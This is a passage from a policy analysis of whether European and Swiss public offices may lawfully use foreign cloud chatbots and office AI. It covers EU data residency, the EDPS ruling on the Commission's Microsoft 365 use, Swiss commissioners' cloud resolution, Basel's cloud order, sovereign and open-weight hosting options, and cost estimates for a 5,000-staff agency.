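An office avoids the transfer rules if its text never leaves the European Economic Area and nobody outside the area can open it. Providers therefore sell "data residency", but the term can cover storage, processing or both. When OpenAI introduced European residency in February 2025, it offered API customers processing in Europe with nothing stored afterwards, and new ChatGPT Enterprise customers storage in Europe, which did not guarantee that the model would run there. In early 2026 Anthropic's own API let customers confine processing to the United States but not to Europe, so an office that wanted Claude in a European data centre had to buy it through a cloud company. Mistral hosts its service in the EU by default.

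Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, completed in February 2025, is the most extensive of these offers. Under it, Microsoft generally stores and processes data from its main business services in the EU and the EFTA countries. Copilot's web searches and its Claude models fall outside the boundary. Microsoft also sends some data abroad for security work, and engineers outside Europe may occasionally need remote access to fix a fault. An office that relies on the boundary has to check whether it covers each feature the office has switched on, and check again when Microsoft adds one.

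Keeping personal data in Europe reduces the number of transfers, but the data can still be subject to US law. The public body therefore has to address that risk in its contract and impact assessment even when it makes no transfer.

### The Commission's Microsoft 365 case

The most thorough test of these rules on a public body concerned the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. The EDPS began investigating in May 2021, after Schrems II, and found on 8 March 2024 that the Commission had broken the rules in three areas. The table draws on the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* and on Wiewiórowski (2025), *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, the Supervisor's letter ending the case.

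| Area | What the EDPS found in March 2024 | What it accepted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The contract did not specify which types of data Microsoft could collect for which purposes, or give it clear enough instructions | The Commission had specified both, issued binding instructions and arranged to bring all its Microsoft 365 services under the stricter terms |
| Transfers | The Commission had not established which data went to whom, in which country and why | The amended contract names the permitted recipients and countries, and Microsoft had moved more staff and data centres to the EU |
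| Disclosures | The Commission had not assessed the laws of all the countries involved, or ensured that only EU or national law could force Microsoft to disclose data processed in Europe or keep a request secret | The contract limits disclosure and secrecy for such data to what EU or national law requires |

The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to comply and to stop all data flows from Microsoft 365 to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision. The order did not stop transfers to Microsoft in the United States, because the Data Privacy Framework already covered them. The EDPS did criticise the Commission for sending data there without effective extra protection after Schrems II, before the framework covered such transfers.

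The Commission submitted a compliance report three days before the deadline and, after further talks with the EDPS, sent final clarifications and contract changes on 3 July 2025. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, closed the case on 11 July, finding that the Commission was now "in control of what happens in its use of Microsoft 365". The Commission and Microsoft had shown that transfers to countries without an adequacy decision had been limited and exceptional since December, and he accepted that the public-interest exception covered those that remained.

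Some of the measures the EDPS accepted were scheduled but not yet in place. The EDPS also noted in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) that it had examined specific provisions and had not confirmed that the Commission complied with the rest of the regulation. The Commission has offered the improved terms to other EU institutions that buy under the same contract, and the EDPS told them to carry out similar assessments of their own.

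The outcome is weakest on disclosures. Wiewiórowski concluded that the Commission had ensured that Microsoft would not hand over data processed in Europe unless European law required it. A month earlier, Microsoft's legal director in France had told the French Senate under oath that he could give no such guarantee. The new terms would make a handover under a US warrant a breach of contract and give Microsoft a good reason to fight the warrant, but they don't bind an American judge. Wiewiórowski's letter does not discuss this conflict. He may have thought the Commission had done everything in its power. That is a reasonable standard for a customer, but it is weaker than "ensured" suggests.

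### From office software to chatbots

The finding on purposes applies even more strongly to chatbots. An office can fairly easily list what data an email system processes, but an official can paste anything into a prompt. The contract therefore has to allow for health data, or the office has to keep such data out of the chatbot. The duty to map transfers also applies, and chatbot providers' subcontractor lists are a good place to start. The finding on disclosures applies too, since OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same US laws as Microsoft.

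The Supervisor tolerated the remaining transfers because Microsoft needed to send the Commission's data to countries without an adequacy decision only occasionally. If a chatbot's model runs in such a country, every prompt is a transfer, and the public-interest exception would not cover these transfers.

Two findings by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) against the Commission rest on rules that apply only to EU institutions. Regulation 2018/1725 requires an institution to show that passing data to a recipient elsewhere in the EU is necessary and proportionate, and the GDPR has no separate rule of this kind. The EDPS also faulted the Commission for using standard clauses with Microsoft's US parent without EDPS authorisation, which a national body does not need if it uses the Commission's approved clauses unchanged.

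The closure of the case does not clear Copilot. The investigation began before Microsoft added an AI assistant to its office suite, and it did not examine wrong answers, memorised personal data or automated decisions. If an institution turned on the Copilot models for which Anthropic is an independent processor, the Microsoft contract that resolved the case would not cover the text sent to them.

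Bargaining power may be the largest difference between the Commission and a small public body. The Commission negotiated for many institutions, backed by a supervisor's order, and still needed 16 months. A town with 20,000 inhabitants has to accept the standard terms or buy something else. The case shows that a public buyer can get much better terms from a large cloud provider, which is a strong argument for joint purchasing.

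### Whether foreign compulsion rules a provider out

Those who consider the use of US chatbots lawful can cite the adequacy decision. It binds national authorities until the Court of Justice annuls it, so an office that sends data to a certified company does not have to show that US law protects the data adequately. The General Court has upheld the decision and the Commission is defending it.

When the text stays in Europe, public bodies can point to courts that judged a provider by its safeguards and did not exclude it because of its owner. In 2022 a procurement tribunal in Baden-Württemberg excluded a bidder that wanted to use the Luxembourg subsidiary of a US cloud company, because the data might be accessed from the United States. The higher regional court in Karlsruhe reversed this in September 2022, ruling that public buyers may trust a bidder's binding promises unless they have concrete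 reasons for doubt. The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk, and for a letter about a tax extension the risk from US authorities is tiny. If the mere possibility of a foreign order disqualified a provider, many European companies with American business would be disqualified too.

Opponents argue that a provider that must obey secret orders can't offer the sufficient guarantees the GDPR requires, because it can't promise to follow the office's instructions or to tell the office when it has stopped following them. The office's contract with the provider does not bind the foreign government. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over data is recognized only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty, and the CLOUD Act on its own is not one. The adequacy decision does not solve this problem, because it covers data that Europeans send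 to certified companies, while a US warrant can reach text that an office meant to keep in Dublin. The safeguards behind the decision also depend on an executive order that the president can withdraw.

This objection stands even if access is unlikely, because the taxpayer never agreed to take the risk. A customer who distrusts a company's chatbot can go elsewhere, but a taxpayer can't choose another tax office. Opponents can also cite the EDPS, which in 2024 treated the Commission's failure to prevent such disclosures as an infringement, without needing to show that one had happened.

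Germany's data-protection authorities took a position between the two in January 2023, when they jointly decided that the mere risk of a foreign parent company or authority demanding data held in Europe is not a transfer, but can make a processor too unreliable to use. A public body therefore has to assess the foreign law, the provider's safeguards and the data in each case. In March 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, let the booking service Doctolib keep vaccination appointments with Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, partly because a trusted third party in France held the encryption keys and the data involved was limited. An ordinary chatbot can't offer that encryption safeguard, and the data is no longer limited if an official pastes in a whole file.

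The legal case is stronger for routine letters while the framework stands, because an office can rely on the adequacy decision in force and courts have accepted contractual promises for data in Europe. It is much weaker for files that US agencies have reason to seek, such as those on sanctions, trade negotiations or a criminal investigation with an American link. For these files there is more than a tiny chance of access, and the main remaining protection is the provider's promise to contest an order. The Court of Justice has not decided whether an office may judge "sufficient guarantees" by how likely access is or must rule access out. Latombe's appeal will not settle this, because it concerns the adequacy decision and not contracts for data that stay in Europe.

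## Why do Swiss authorities disagree about foreign cloud AI?

Switzerland is outside the EU, so its public bodies follow Swiss data-protection law. Like authorities in Germany and France, they must decide whether an office may trust a provider that a foreign state can compel. Swiss authorities disagree more sharply, partly because the federal administration and the 26 cantons work under different laws. The country's data-protection commissioners have also agreed on a stricter line than some governments they supervise want to follow.

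### Which law binds which office

The Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) binds federal bodies and private companies. Cantons and communes follow cantonal data protection acts and answer to cantonal supervisors. The cantons collect income tax, so the taxpayer's letter would normally go to a cantonal office, and the FADP would not govern what the clerk does with it. Communes also add their own rules. The city of Bern, for example, has a fact sheet on generative AI for its staff (Stadt Bern, 2025).

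Under the FADP, an office that gives data to a processor remains responsible for that data and has to choose, instruct and check the processor. Processing specially protected data, such as information about health, religion or social assistance, generally requires a basis in an act of parliament. Information about the taxpayer's cancer would fall into this category.

Personal data may go abroad if the Federal Council, the Swiss government, has listed the country as offering adequate protection. Since 15 September 2024 the list has included the United States, but only for companies certified under the Swiss–US Data Privacy Framework. It relies on the same US safeguards as the EU version, so the dismissals at the American watchdogs weaken it too. The Swiss framework would not lapse automatically if the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU one, but the federal data-protection commissioner rejected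 its predecessor in September 2020, less than two months after the court annulled the EU equivalent in its Schrems II judgment.

Official secrecy is a separate duty, and the criminal code punishes officials who disclose secrets learned through their work, whether or not the secrets concern a person. Officials may involve helpers, known as auxiliary persons, who are then bound by the same duty. Lawyers disagree about whether a large foreign cloud company can be such a helper.

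The Information Security Act, in force since 2024, covers the federal authorities. It defines three levels of classified information: internal, confidential and secret. A federal office has to assess how much protection the information needs before putting a new system into use, and again every five years.

### What federal staff may put into Microsoft 365

The federal administration described itself as in effect dependent on Microsoft's office products, according to a March 2023 text by the federal commissioner that the legal research service Omnilex reproduced. Microsoft was about to end support for the version the administration used, and the successors worked only with a cloud connection. The administration thought changing suppliers would be too risky and laborious because many of its specialised programs relied on Microsoft's products, so it moved to Microsoft 365.

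Swiss law requires a legal basis for everything the state does. Unternährer and Aebischer (2025) set out the legal case for using Microsoft 365 in *Rechtsgrundlagenanalyse für den Einsatz von Microsoft (M365)*, written for the Federal Chancellery, which steers the administration's IT. They argue that office software needs no separate statute because it only supports an agency's task, and the law that creates the task also lets the agency obtain the tools. This reasoning suits a chatbot that shortens letters, but it is harder to apply to one that ranks applications for social assistance, because that chatbot does part of the task itself.

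The Chancellery's directives add limits according to the type of information. The table also includes the separate rule for AI tools.

| Type of information | Microsoft 365 cloud services | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary personal data | Yes | No |
| Specially protected personal data | No, except in encrypted Teams calls | No |
| Classified as internal | No, except in encrypted Teams calls | No |
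| Classified as confidential | Only in Office programs installed on the device, with approved encryption | No |

The exception for Teams, Microsoft's program for calls and chat, lets staff discuss a person's illness in end-to-end encrypted calls, because only the callers' devices can decode the conversation. Staff may not have Teams transcribe the call, because a transcription program has to process the words in readable form. A chatbot also has to process text in readable form.

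Unternährer and Aebischer consider the risk of access by US authorities manageable ("überschaubar"), though they do not rule it out. They point out that providers can contest orders and rarely hand over the content of customers' files, and that the Swiss–US framework allows transfers to certified companies. They also write that only investigators of serious crimes can use the CLOUD Act, but US law sets no such threshold for warrants. They mention FISA, but the limits they then describe apply to criminal investigations. Their conclusion is therefore fairly convincing about access by prosecutors and much less so about access by intelligence agencies.

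They add that Microsoft cannot be made to decrypt data if it has no key, which helps with archives but not with prompts.

### No personal data in AI tools

The Swiss Federal Administration's *Fact sheet on the use of generative AI tools* (2024) encourages staff to experiment but tells them never to enter any personal data, classified information, or unclassified text subject to official or professional secrecy. They may summarise published reports, draft slides or ask for ideas for code, but may not translate a CV or paste in a named citizen's enquiry unchanged.

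Removing the name is not always enough because a date of birth, gender and place of residence can together identify someone, according to the fact sheet. To use the taxpayer's letter, a clerk would have to remove so many details that reading it herself would be quicker.

The Federal Administration wrote the rule for tools "available on the internet", partly out of concern that providers might train on users' prompts. Business contracts now generally exclude such training unless the customer agrees. Even so, Unternährer and Aebischer applied the fact sheet to Microsoft's Copilot in July 2025. As a result, a federal employee may write an email containing a citizen's address in Microsoft 365 but may not ask Copilot to shorten it, even if both run under the same contract. The rule is easy to remember and keeps personal data away from features whose data handling changes often. But it applies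 equally to a personal ChatGPT account and a controlled business service, and the Danish authority's experience suggests that some staff will ignore such a ban.

The fact sheet probably still applies, although the government's plans have since changed. The Bundesamt für Statistik, the federal statistical office, listed a staff handbook on AI systems and documents on the legal framework in an announcement of its AI plans. In September 2026 the Chancellery reduced its AI programme for 2026 to 2028 from eight measures to six because its budget had shrunk, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesverwaltung kündigt neue Priorisierung ihrer KI-Projekte an* (2026). The cut makes it less likely that the fact sheet will be replaced soon.

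The Federal Council then adopted a report and guidelines on automation in October. Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026) lists the aims as faster handling of applications, common translation tools and quicker checks of invoices and contracts, and mentions no new rule on personal data. Guidelines that call for trustworthy and human-centred AI do not by themselves lift a specific ban, so a cautious official should keep following the ban.

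The two policies will eventually conflict. Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026) reports that the government wants to automate more of the review of individual cases. Reviewing a grant application, for example, requires the applicant's data. The government could argue that the fact sheet covers only tools on the open internet, and run the review systems on the Swiss Government Cloud, the federal cloud now under construction. Otherwise it will have to write a new rule.

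### The commissioners' resolution

Privatim, the conference of Swiss data-protection commissioners, addressed cloud services in general in its *Resolution zur Auslagerung von Datenbearbeitungen in die Cloud* (18 November 2025). The resolution concerns software that large international providers run online, such as Microsoft 365. The commissioners argue that, in most cases, public bodies may not use such software for specially protected personal data or for personal data under a statutory duty of secrecy. For other personal data, an authority has to analyse the risks of each project and reduce them to an acceptable level.

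The commissioners give five reasons. The first, and the strongest for chatbots, is that most of these services lack true end-to-end encryption, so the provider can read the text.

They also argue that global companies are too opaque for a Swiss authority to check whether they keep their promises. Providers use long chains of subcontractors and can change their terms unilaterally. The changes in Anthropic's role within Copilot during 2026 support this argument.

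The commissioners' third reason is the weakest. They write that an authority cannot influence how likely a violation of fundamental rights is, and can only limit the damage by keeping sensitive data out. But an office can make a violation less likely by choosing a provider with a short retention period, switching off web search, removing names before sending a text and refusing preview models. The European Commission obtained better contract terms by negotiating. These measures do not eliminate the risk, but the Swiss commissioners claim that they do not reduce its likelihood at all.

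The fourth reason is legal uncertainty about secrecy. The commissioners argue that an office is not free to hire whichever company it likes as a helper just because the criminal code binds helpers to secrecy. *Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a briefing by the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, treats the question as largely settled, on the view that an authority may use a cloud provider it carefully selects, instructs and supervises. An official who misjudges this could face prosecution, so caution is understandable. The uncertainty does not show that the practice is unlawful, but it is a reason to ask parliament or a court to clarify the law.

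The commissioners correctly say that the CLOUD Act lets US authorities obtain data from American providers even if the servers are in Switzerland, but they do not discuss how often this happens.

The resolution records how the commissioners interpret the law but is not itself a law, and each commissioner can apply that interpretation in their own canton. The canton of Glarus used its right to opt out. *Verfassungs- und völkerrechtliche Vorgaben der Bekanntgabe von Personendaten ins Ausland*, a legal opinion on the canton of Bern's website, goes further than the resolution. It concludes that an authority may not use a US provider's cloud for personal data unless it encrypts the data and manages the key itself.

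The scope of the resolution depends largely on what counts as a "statutory duty of secrecy". If the term means special duties such as tax or medical secrecy, an office could still use Microsoft 365 for much of its ordinary correspondence. If it includes general official secrecy, which covers most unpublished information about citizens, the exception would apply to almost everything, and the rule for other personal data would rarely apply. The taxpayer's letter falls under the resolution on either reading, because it contains health data and is subject to tax secrecy.

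### A key the model cannot do without

The commissioners allow international online software for sensitive data only if the authority encrypts the data itself and the provider has no access to the key. This works for stored tax files but not for a chatbot, because the provider's servers must process a letter in readable form to summarise it, even with zero data retention.

Confidential computing comes closest, since the provider's staff cannot get the key by ordinary means. On a literal reading, this might satisfy the commissioners. But their first reason is to keep the provider from accessing readable text, and the provider would still write the program that handles the letter. A commissioner could reasonably decide either way, but the usual office chatbots don't offer confidential computing.

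Alternatively, an office could replace names and numbers with codes and keep to itself the list that links the codes to people. This could work for a short enquiry about opening hours or a building permit. It would fail for the taxpayer's letter, because the other details could identify her. An office that runs a model on its own servers avoids the problem, because no outside provider receives the text.

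The resolution amounts to a ban on using ordinary foreign chatbots for sensitive data, which is close to federal practice. The Chancellery also keeps specially protected data out of Microsoft's cloud services, apart from encrypted calls, and its AI rule is stricter than the resolution because it excludes ordinary personal data too. The commissioners and the Chancellery disagree about the reason for these limits. The Chancellery treats them as its own decision, made after weighing the risks, which it could relax later. The commissioners believe the law requires them, so a government could not simply decide to accept more risk.

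### The case against a general ban

A critique of the resolution on the Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch mainly objects that the commissioners never compare large cloud providers with the realistic alternatives. A small canton's own server may have late updates, weak passwords and one overworked administrator. If Microsoft protects the data better against criminals, that gain might outweigh a remote chance of access by US authorities. The critique also faults the commissioners for discussing how to reduce the severity of violations without first showing that using the cloud violates anyone's rights.

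The critique also questions the focus on specially protected data, arguing that US intelligence agencies are probably more interested in payment or telecommunications data than in someone's medical history. This is a fair point about which data the agencies are likely to seek, but the law protects health data more strictly because disclosure can seriously harm the person concerned, whoever obtains the data.

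On the Swiss–US framework, datenrecht.ch complains that the commissioners ignore the Federal Council's deliberate finding that certified US companies offer adequate protection. The federal commissioner, Adrian Lobsiger, gave this some support in a presentation to a parliamentary group's hearing. Under the heading of differing assessments, *Public Cloud und Datenschutz* (Lobsiger, 2025) lists the view that the finding is binding for data-protection law and that the risk of US access to official secrets is low and acceptable given the gain in technical security. Lobsiger's slides also point out that Swiss prosecutors can search computers in Switzerland, so a criminal investigation can reach data held there too.

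The adequacy finding addresses only part of the resolution. It allows data to go to certified companies in the United States, but it does not release officials from tax or medical secrecy. It is also part of an ordinance under the FADP, which does not govern cantonal offices, so its weight there depends on each canton's law.

Lawyers at Bär & Karrer report that in five cases Microsoft gave US authorities the content of files that belonged to non-American business customers and were stored outside the United States. One of these customers was in the EU and worked as a contractor for the US government. Such disclosures made up 0.008% of all requests Microsoft received worldwide, and none involved a public body.

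The percentage is less reassuring than it seems. It is small because most requests concern private users' accounts, so it doesn't measure a canton's own risk. The five cases are more informative, because Microsoft has a great many business customers abroad. But they don't cover FISA, which the briefing mentions and then sets aside.

The briefing also sees risks in European providers. In September 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data stored in Europe, on the grounds that the company was virtually present in Canada through a subsidiary. Bär & Karrer's lawyers conclude that an authority should assess the likelihood and the possible damage separately for each project. They accept that this may lead it to keep some files, such as intelligence material or sensitive foreign-policy documents, out of a foreign cloud.

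### Estimating a risk that nobody can observe

The canton of Zurich has tried to quantify the risk of foreign access. According to a list of articles on datenrecht.ch, its government used a model by the lawyer David Rosenthal when it approved Microsoft 365, with a risk threshold of 10% over five years. The model breaks foreign access down into steps and multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose an office estimates a 2% chance that US investigators will want some of its data within five years, a 30% chance that they will go to the provider with an order instead of asking for legal assistance, and a 50% chance that the order will survive a challenge. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.3%, far below the threshold in Zurich's rule. If the true values were twice the estimates, the result would be 2.4%, which is eight times higher but still acceptable under the rule.

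The method forces an office to state its assumptions, unlike a general statement that the risk is low. But 10% is a generous limit for tax or health files. More importantly, there is little data for estimating the first step for intelligence agencies, since providers may not disclose individual FISA orders. An office that enters 2% there is guessing, and the later calculations can't correct for that.

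As datenrecht.ch accepts, an authority may not interfere with fundamental rights if an equivalent alternative would avoid the interference. The federal administration concluded in 2023 that it had no practical alternative to Microsoft, largely because its own programs depended on it. Under this test, the more an office depends on a provider, the more easily it can justify staying. A fair comparison would have to include the alternatives the office could have in five years if it started preparing now.

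The critics' last argument, made by datenrecht.ch, is that a general ban on foreign services for certain data is a political choice for the legislature. This has some merit, because the resolution affects thousands of offices and involves trade-offs between security, cost and sovereignty. But parliaments have already ordered public bodies to use only processors that protect the data, and they created commissioners to apply that rule. A commissioner who finds that a particular service fails to protect the data is applying it. The argument is stronger when commissioners announce a rule for a whole class of services without examining any of them.

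Some public buyers are acting before the dispute is settled. Bär & Karrer's lawyers cite a February 2026 tender for a health-data infrastructure in which the Federal Office of Public Health excludes any component that depends technically or legally on a foreign jurisdiction.

### What the auditors found at 54,000 workplaces

The federal administration finished moving to Microsoft 365 at the end of 2025. The Federal Audit Office (EFK) examined the result between February and April 2026 and published its report in October. The federal IT office moved about 54,000 workplaces in 14 months, according to Inside IT's *EFK sieht Verbesserungsbedarf bei M365 beim Bund* (2026), and the auditors' assessment was broadly positive.

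Netzwoche's *Bund muss bei der Datensicherung von Microsoft 365 nachbessern* (2026) reports that the auditors praised how the administration handles changes. Specialist teams assess new functions in advance, and a steering committee must approve the riskiest changes and can veto the others. But the auditors found gaps in security monitoring and backups.

They also found that Microsoft can release some updates without announcing them in its message centre. They called this a risk inherent in the system and made no recommendation. This supports the commissioners' argument that authorities can't fully check large providers, because a committee can't veto a change it doesn't know about. The consequences are greater for AI features, since an update can send text to another company. A commune with one IT employee is unlikely to do better than an organisation with 54,000 workplaces, expert teams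 and a committee.

The auditors judged the safeguards adequate for the "currently restrictive" use of Microsoft 365, according to the press release in providerliste.ch's *Bund Pruefung der Sicherheit und Nutzbarkeit von Microsoft 365* (2026). Federal staff may now process only unclassified information there. If the administration allowed more sensitive files, it could no longer rely on the auditors' approval.

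The restriction relies partly on labels. The EFK's *Brief analysis of the impact on users of document labelling* (2025) describes rules that require staff to mark each Office document with a confidentiality level, including older ones they work on again. Software can then block certain uses. Employees make mistakes when they label thousands of files, and correct labels do not always help, as the Copilot Chat fault of early 2026 showed.

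Labels and encryption don't help if the service stops. One assessment on Lobsiger's slides calls denial of service the biggest problem, and the slides mention the International Criminal Court. The city of Lucerne is preparing for that risk. Inside IT reported in October that the city wants to store backups of its Microsoft data without using Microsoft. An office that accepts the small risk of US access can still have good reasons to reduce its dependence on the provider.

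### The order in Basel

In November 2026 Danielle Kaufmann, the data-protection commissioner of Basel-Stadt, issued a binding order, the strongest tool available to her, to stop the canton from moving part of its network to a US cloud provider. The case does not involve AI, but her reasoning applies to any text that an outside company can read.

The canton wanted to replace two systems that it runs itself, a virtual private network (VPN) that lets staff connect securely from home and a web proxy that controls which websites they can open. Today, an employee's encrypted connection ends on the canton's own equipment, but under the plan it would end in the provider's data centre, which would check the traffic and pass it on (Fichter, 2026, *Basler Datenschützerin stoppt Cloud-Pläne für das Kantonsnetz*).

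The provider would break the encryption on the canton's traffic to inspect the contents for threats. It could then read most of that traffic, including health and tax data, case files and passwords, according to Kaufmann's notice of the order, the Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Weisung zur Auslagerung der kantonalen VPN- und Web Proxy-Lösungen in die Cloud* (2026).

Neither the canton nor Kaufmann has named the provider. Several sources in the canton's IT department told Fichter that it is Palo Alto Networks, with its Prisma Access service. In the commentary *Kanton Basel-Stadt*, the Swiss lawyer Steiger (2026) had already inferred this from public documents. Palo Alto Networks offers a location in Zurich but says it runs such locations on the infrastructure of large cloud companies such as Google or Amazon. Using the Zurich location would therefore add another American company to the chain of providers.

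Kaufmann should have had the chance to review the project before the canton signed a contract. She learned of it late, from worried employees, and first recommended against it. When the responsible office decided to go ahead anyway, she issued the order. Supervision is weak here because a commissioner can't examine a project that nobody reports. An office can easily fail to report a new chatbot feature too, since switching one on often involves no new contract.

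She improved on the resolution's reasoning by comparing the plan with its alternatives, which the critics had accused the commissioners of not doing. The canton could extend its existing system and had shown no special urgency, and as far as she knew, the other cantons still used local systems for the same purpose. She concluded that the risks were disproportionate because the canton could avoid them. Someone who accepts the critics' test could therefore agree with the order.

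The reasoning applies only partly to chatbots. A network provider would handle nearly everything the administration sends, whereas a chatbot receives what officials choose to enter. The alternatives also differ, because a canton already owns a working VPN but may not have its own model that summarises letters well. For a simple summary, the clerk can always read the letter instead, but at three minutes a letter the time adds up quickly. A commissioner who wanted to stop a chatbot on Kaufmann's grounds would have to show that a local model or reading the letters would work well enough.

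Inside IT's *Basel rekurriert gegen Datenschützerin* (1 December 2026) reports that the IT office of Basel's finance department has given notice of an appeal to the cantonal appeal court. The office has 30 days from receiving the order to give its reasons and can ask for more time. The court could decide whether a provider's technical ability to read the data is enough to make outsourcing unlawful, which would affect every cantonal office that uses a foreign chatbot. It could instead rule only on the missed consultation or on the alternatives available for a VPN, and leave that question open.

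## What do own or domestic hosting and open-weight models solve, and at what cost?

An office that wants to keep its letters away from foreign companies can pay a domestic firm to run a language model, or run one on its own servers. Open-weight models make both easier. Many companies sell such arrangements as "sovereign AI". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that private firms may end up defining "sovereign" on their own terms, so a buyer has to check what each arrangement prevents.

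### Five levels of control

| Arrangement | Who can store prompts | Foreign order for the data | Foreign cut-off | Unannounced model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US provider's "sovereign" cloud | The provider, within its contract | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| European or Swiss host, licensed model | The host | Unlikely if the host has no US parent | Possible through the licence | Depends on the contract |
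| Open-weight model at a domestic host | The host | Unlikely if the host has no US parent | Unlikely, except for new chips | Possible, but the agency can take the old version elsewhere |
| Open-weight model in the agency's data centre | The agency | Only through the agency's own government | Unlikely, except for new chips | None |
| Publicly built model | Depends on where it runs | Depends on where it runs | Depends on where it runs | Depends on where it runs |

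A US provider's sovereign offer requires the least change from an office that already uses its services. Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, have also promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which suggests that such an order could reach them. Microsoft, AWS and Google also sell disconnected systems, which run in the customer's own building without a link to the provider's cloud. These protect data far better, but the customer still depends on the vendor for updates.

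With a licensed model, a European host runs software that another company owns. OpenAI and SAP announced such an arrangement for Germany's public sector in September 2025, on an SAP cloud that uses Microsoft technology. The host holds the prompts, so a warrant served on the developer should not produce them. However, if the US government ordered an American developer to stop serving foreigners, as it did with Fable 5, the developer would have to end the licence. The copy on the German servers might still work, but the host would have to break its contract to keep using it.

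Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that an agency has already downloaded. The agency can move the same version from one host to another and keep its prompts and test results, which removes much of the lock-in. It should read the licence before downloading, because "open" models can come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds rights to the model from companies based in the EU.

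An agency that hosts a model in its own data centre also decides how long to keep logs and when to change models. Foreign investigators would have to ask its government for legal assistance.

The protection of prompts depends on who hosts the model, so a publicly built model such as the Swiss Apertus protects them no better than a downloaded commercial one. Public development does let the state document the training data, support small languages and decide whether to train a successor.

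### What the "sovereign" label covers

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed the AI sovereignty products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They found real gains in control over data and computing, but concluded that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the sellers.

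Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries by June 2026. These are ready-made data centres, often run by domestic telecom companies. The text stays in the country, but moving to another chip maker would mean rewriting a lot of software. OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its "OpenAI for Countries" programme. Partners can adapt its models to their language and run them locally, but cannot inspect or change the underlying system. OpenAI has also shelved a large data-centre project in Britain, so a partner government can lose a project even without a dispute.

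Smaller firms outside the United States offer more choice, but Meinhardt and colleagues found that all those they reviewed depended on foreign technology, such as Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud or models from foreign laboratories. A foreign company can also buy a domestic supplier. The Canadian company Cohere is acquiring Aleph Alpha, a German developer, so an authority that chose Aleph Alpha as a domestic supplier will then depend on a Canadian-owned company.

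The report rests on public announcements, so it is better evidence of what the companies promise than of how the systems perform. The Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the report's four authors consults for Google. The finding runs against the sponsors' marketing, which makes it more credible. The recommendation to accept some dependence in return for access to the best models suits the sponsors better, but it is also sensible for most countries, since almost none could build everything themselves.

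### A framework for buying or building

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers governments a way to choose between buying and building a model. Buying ranges from paying per token through an API to renting a dedicated copy of a model. Building ranges from adapting an open-weight model to training one from scratch. In between, a government can license a company's base model and train it further on its own servers, or set up a domestic cloud with a foreign partner. It can also keep its documents in its own database and have a purchased model answer from them. A Singaporean agency uses this last method to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter.

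Before comparing these options, a government should establish what tasks the model is for, whether staff will use it, and who will replace it when it becomes outdated. It then compares the options on seven criteria. The table applies these criteria to the invented agency with 5,000 staff from the discussion of lock-in, which here includes the tax office with 2,000 letters a day.

| Criterion | What it means for this agency |
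|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Losing the summaries would add 100 hours of work a day, so a cut-off would hurt quickly |
| Privacy, safety and security | Letters contain health data and fall under tax secrecy, which favours a domestic host or own servers |
| Cost | Paying per token is cheapest at this volume (see below) |
| Economic development | Hardly relevant to a single agency |
| Skills, hardware and energy | The agency has no engineers who have run large models |
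| Language, culture and law | Most models write good German; Romansh would need testing |
| Changing prices and abilities | A long commitment to one machine or model is risky |

For this agency, the criteria point to an open-weight model at a domestic host for the letters and a commercial chatbot for text that isn't sensitive. Lu and colleagues expect most governments to end up with a mix like this. They also recommend agreeing in advance which changes would reopen the decision, such as a price rise, a new vendor policy or a big improvement in open models.

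The framework assigns no weights to the criteria, so two officials could use it and reach opposite conclusions. It also has no separate category for running somebody else's open-weight model unchanged, which is what many agencies would do. Several of its authors helped build national models in Singapore and Switzerland, but they advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt existing open models, because training from scratch is extremely costly.

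They less convincingly cite New York City's legal chatbot as an example of the risk of building. The chatbot cost more than $600,000 and gave unreliable advice until the city shut it down, but it ran on Microsoft's AI services, so it mainly shows the danger of releasing a tool without enough testing.

### What it costs an agency with 5,000 staff

The following comparison uses round assumptions, not quotes from suppliers:

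- Each employee uses 300,000 tokens a month, enough to summarise 30 letters a day at about 500 tokens each, including the summary. The agency as a whole uses 1.5 billion.
- A leading US model costs $5 per million tokens on average, and an open-weight model at a European host costs $1.
- An agency that pays per token needs one engineer to maintain its chat page.
- Own hosting needs three engineers and two servers, so that the service continues if one server fails. Each server has eight AI chips, costs $400,000 and lasts four years. It can hold a model with about 700 billion parameters, roughly the size of the largest ones from DeepSeek and Mistral.
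- Maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price a year. The servers and their cooling draw 26 kilowatts around the clock, at $0.25 per kilowatt-hour.
- An engineer costs $180,000 a year, including social contributions.

| Arrangement | Model or hardware per month | Engineers per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model at a European host | $1,500 | $15,000 | $16,500 |
| Leading US model through an API | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
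| Open-weight model on own servers | $28,000 | $45,000 | $73,000 |
| Chat subscription at $25 per person | $125,000 | none | $125,000 |

Whether own hosting saves money depends on how the agency would otherwise pay. Own servers become cheaper than subscriptions for everyone at about 2,900 employees. The agency would have to use about 11.6 billion tokens a month, nearly eight times what it uses, before own servers were cheaper than the US model's API, and 58 billion before they were cheaper than the European host.

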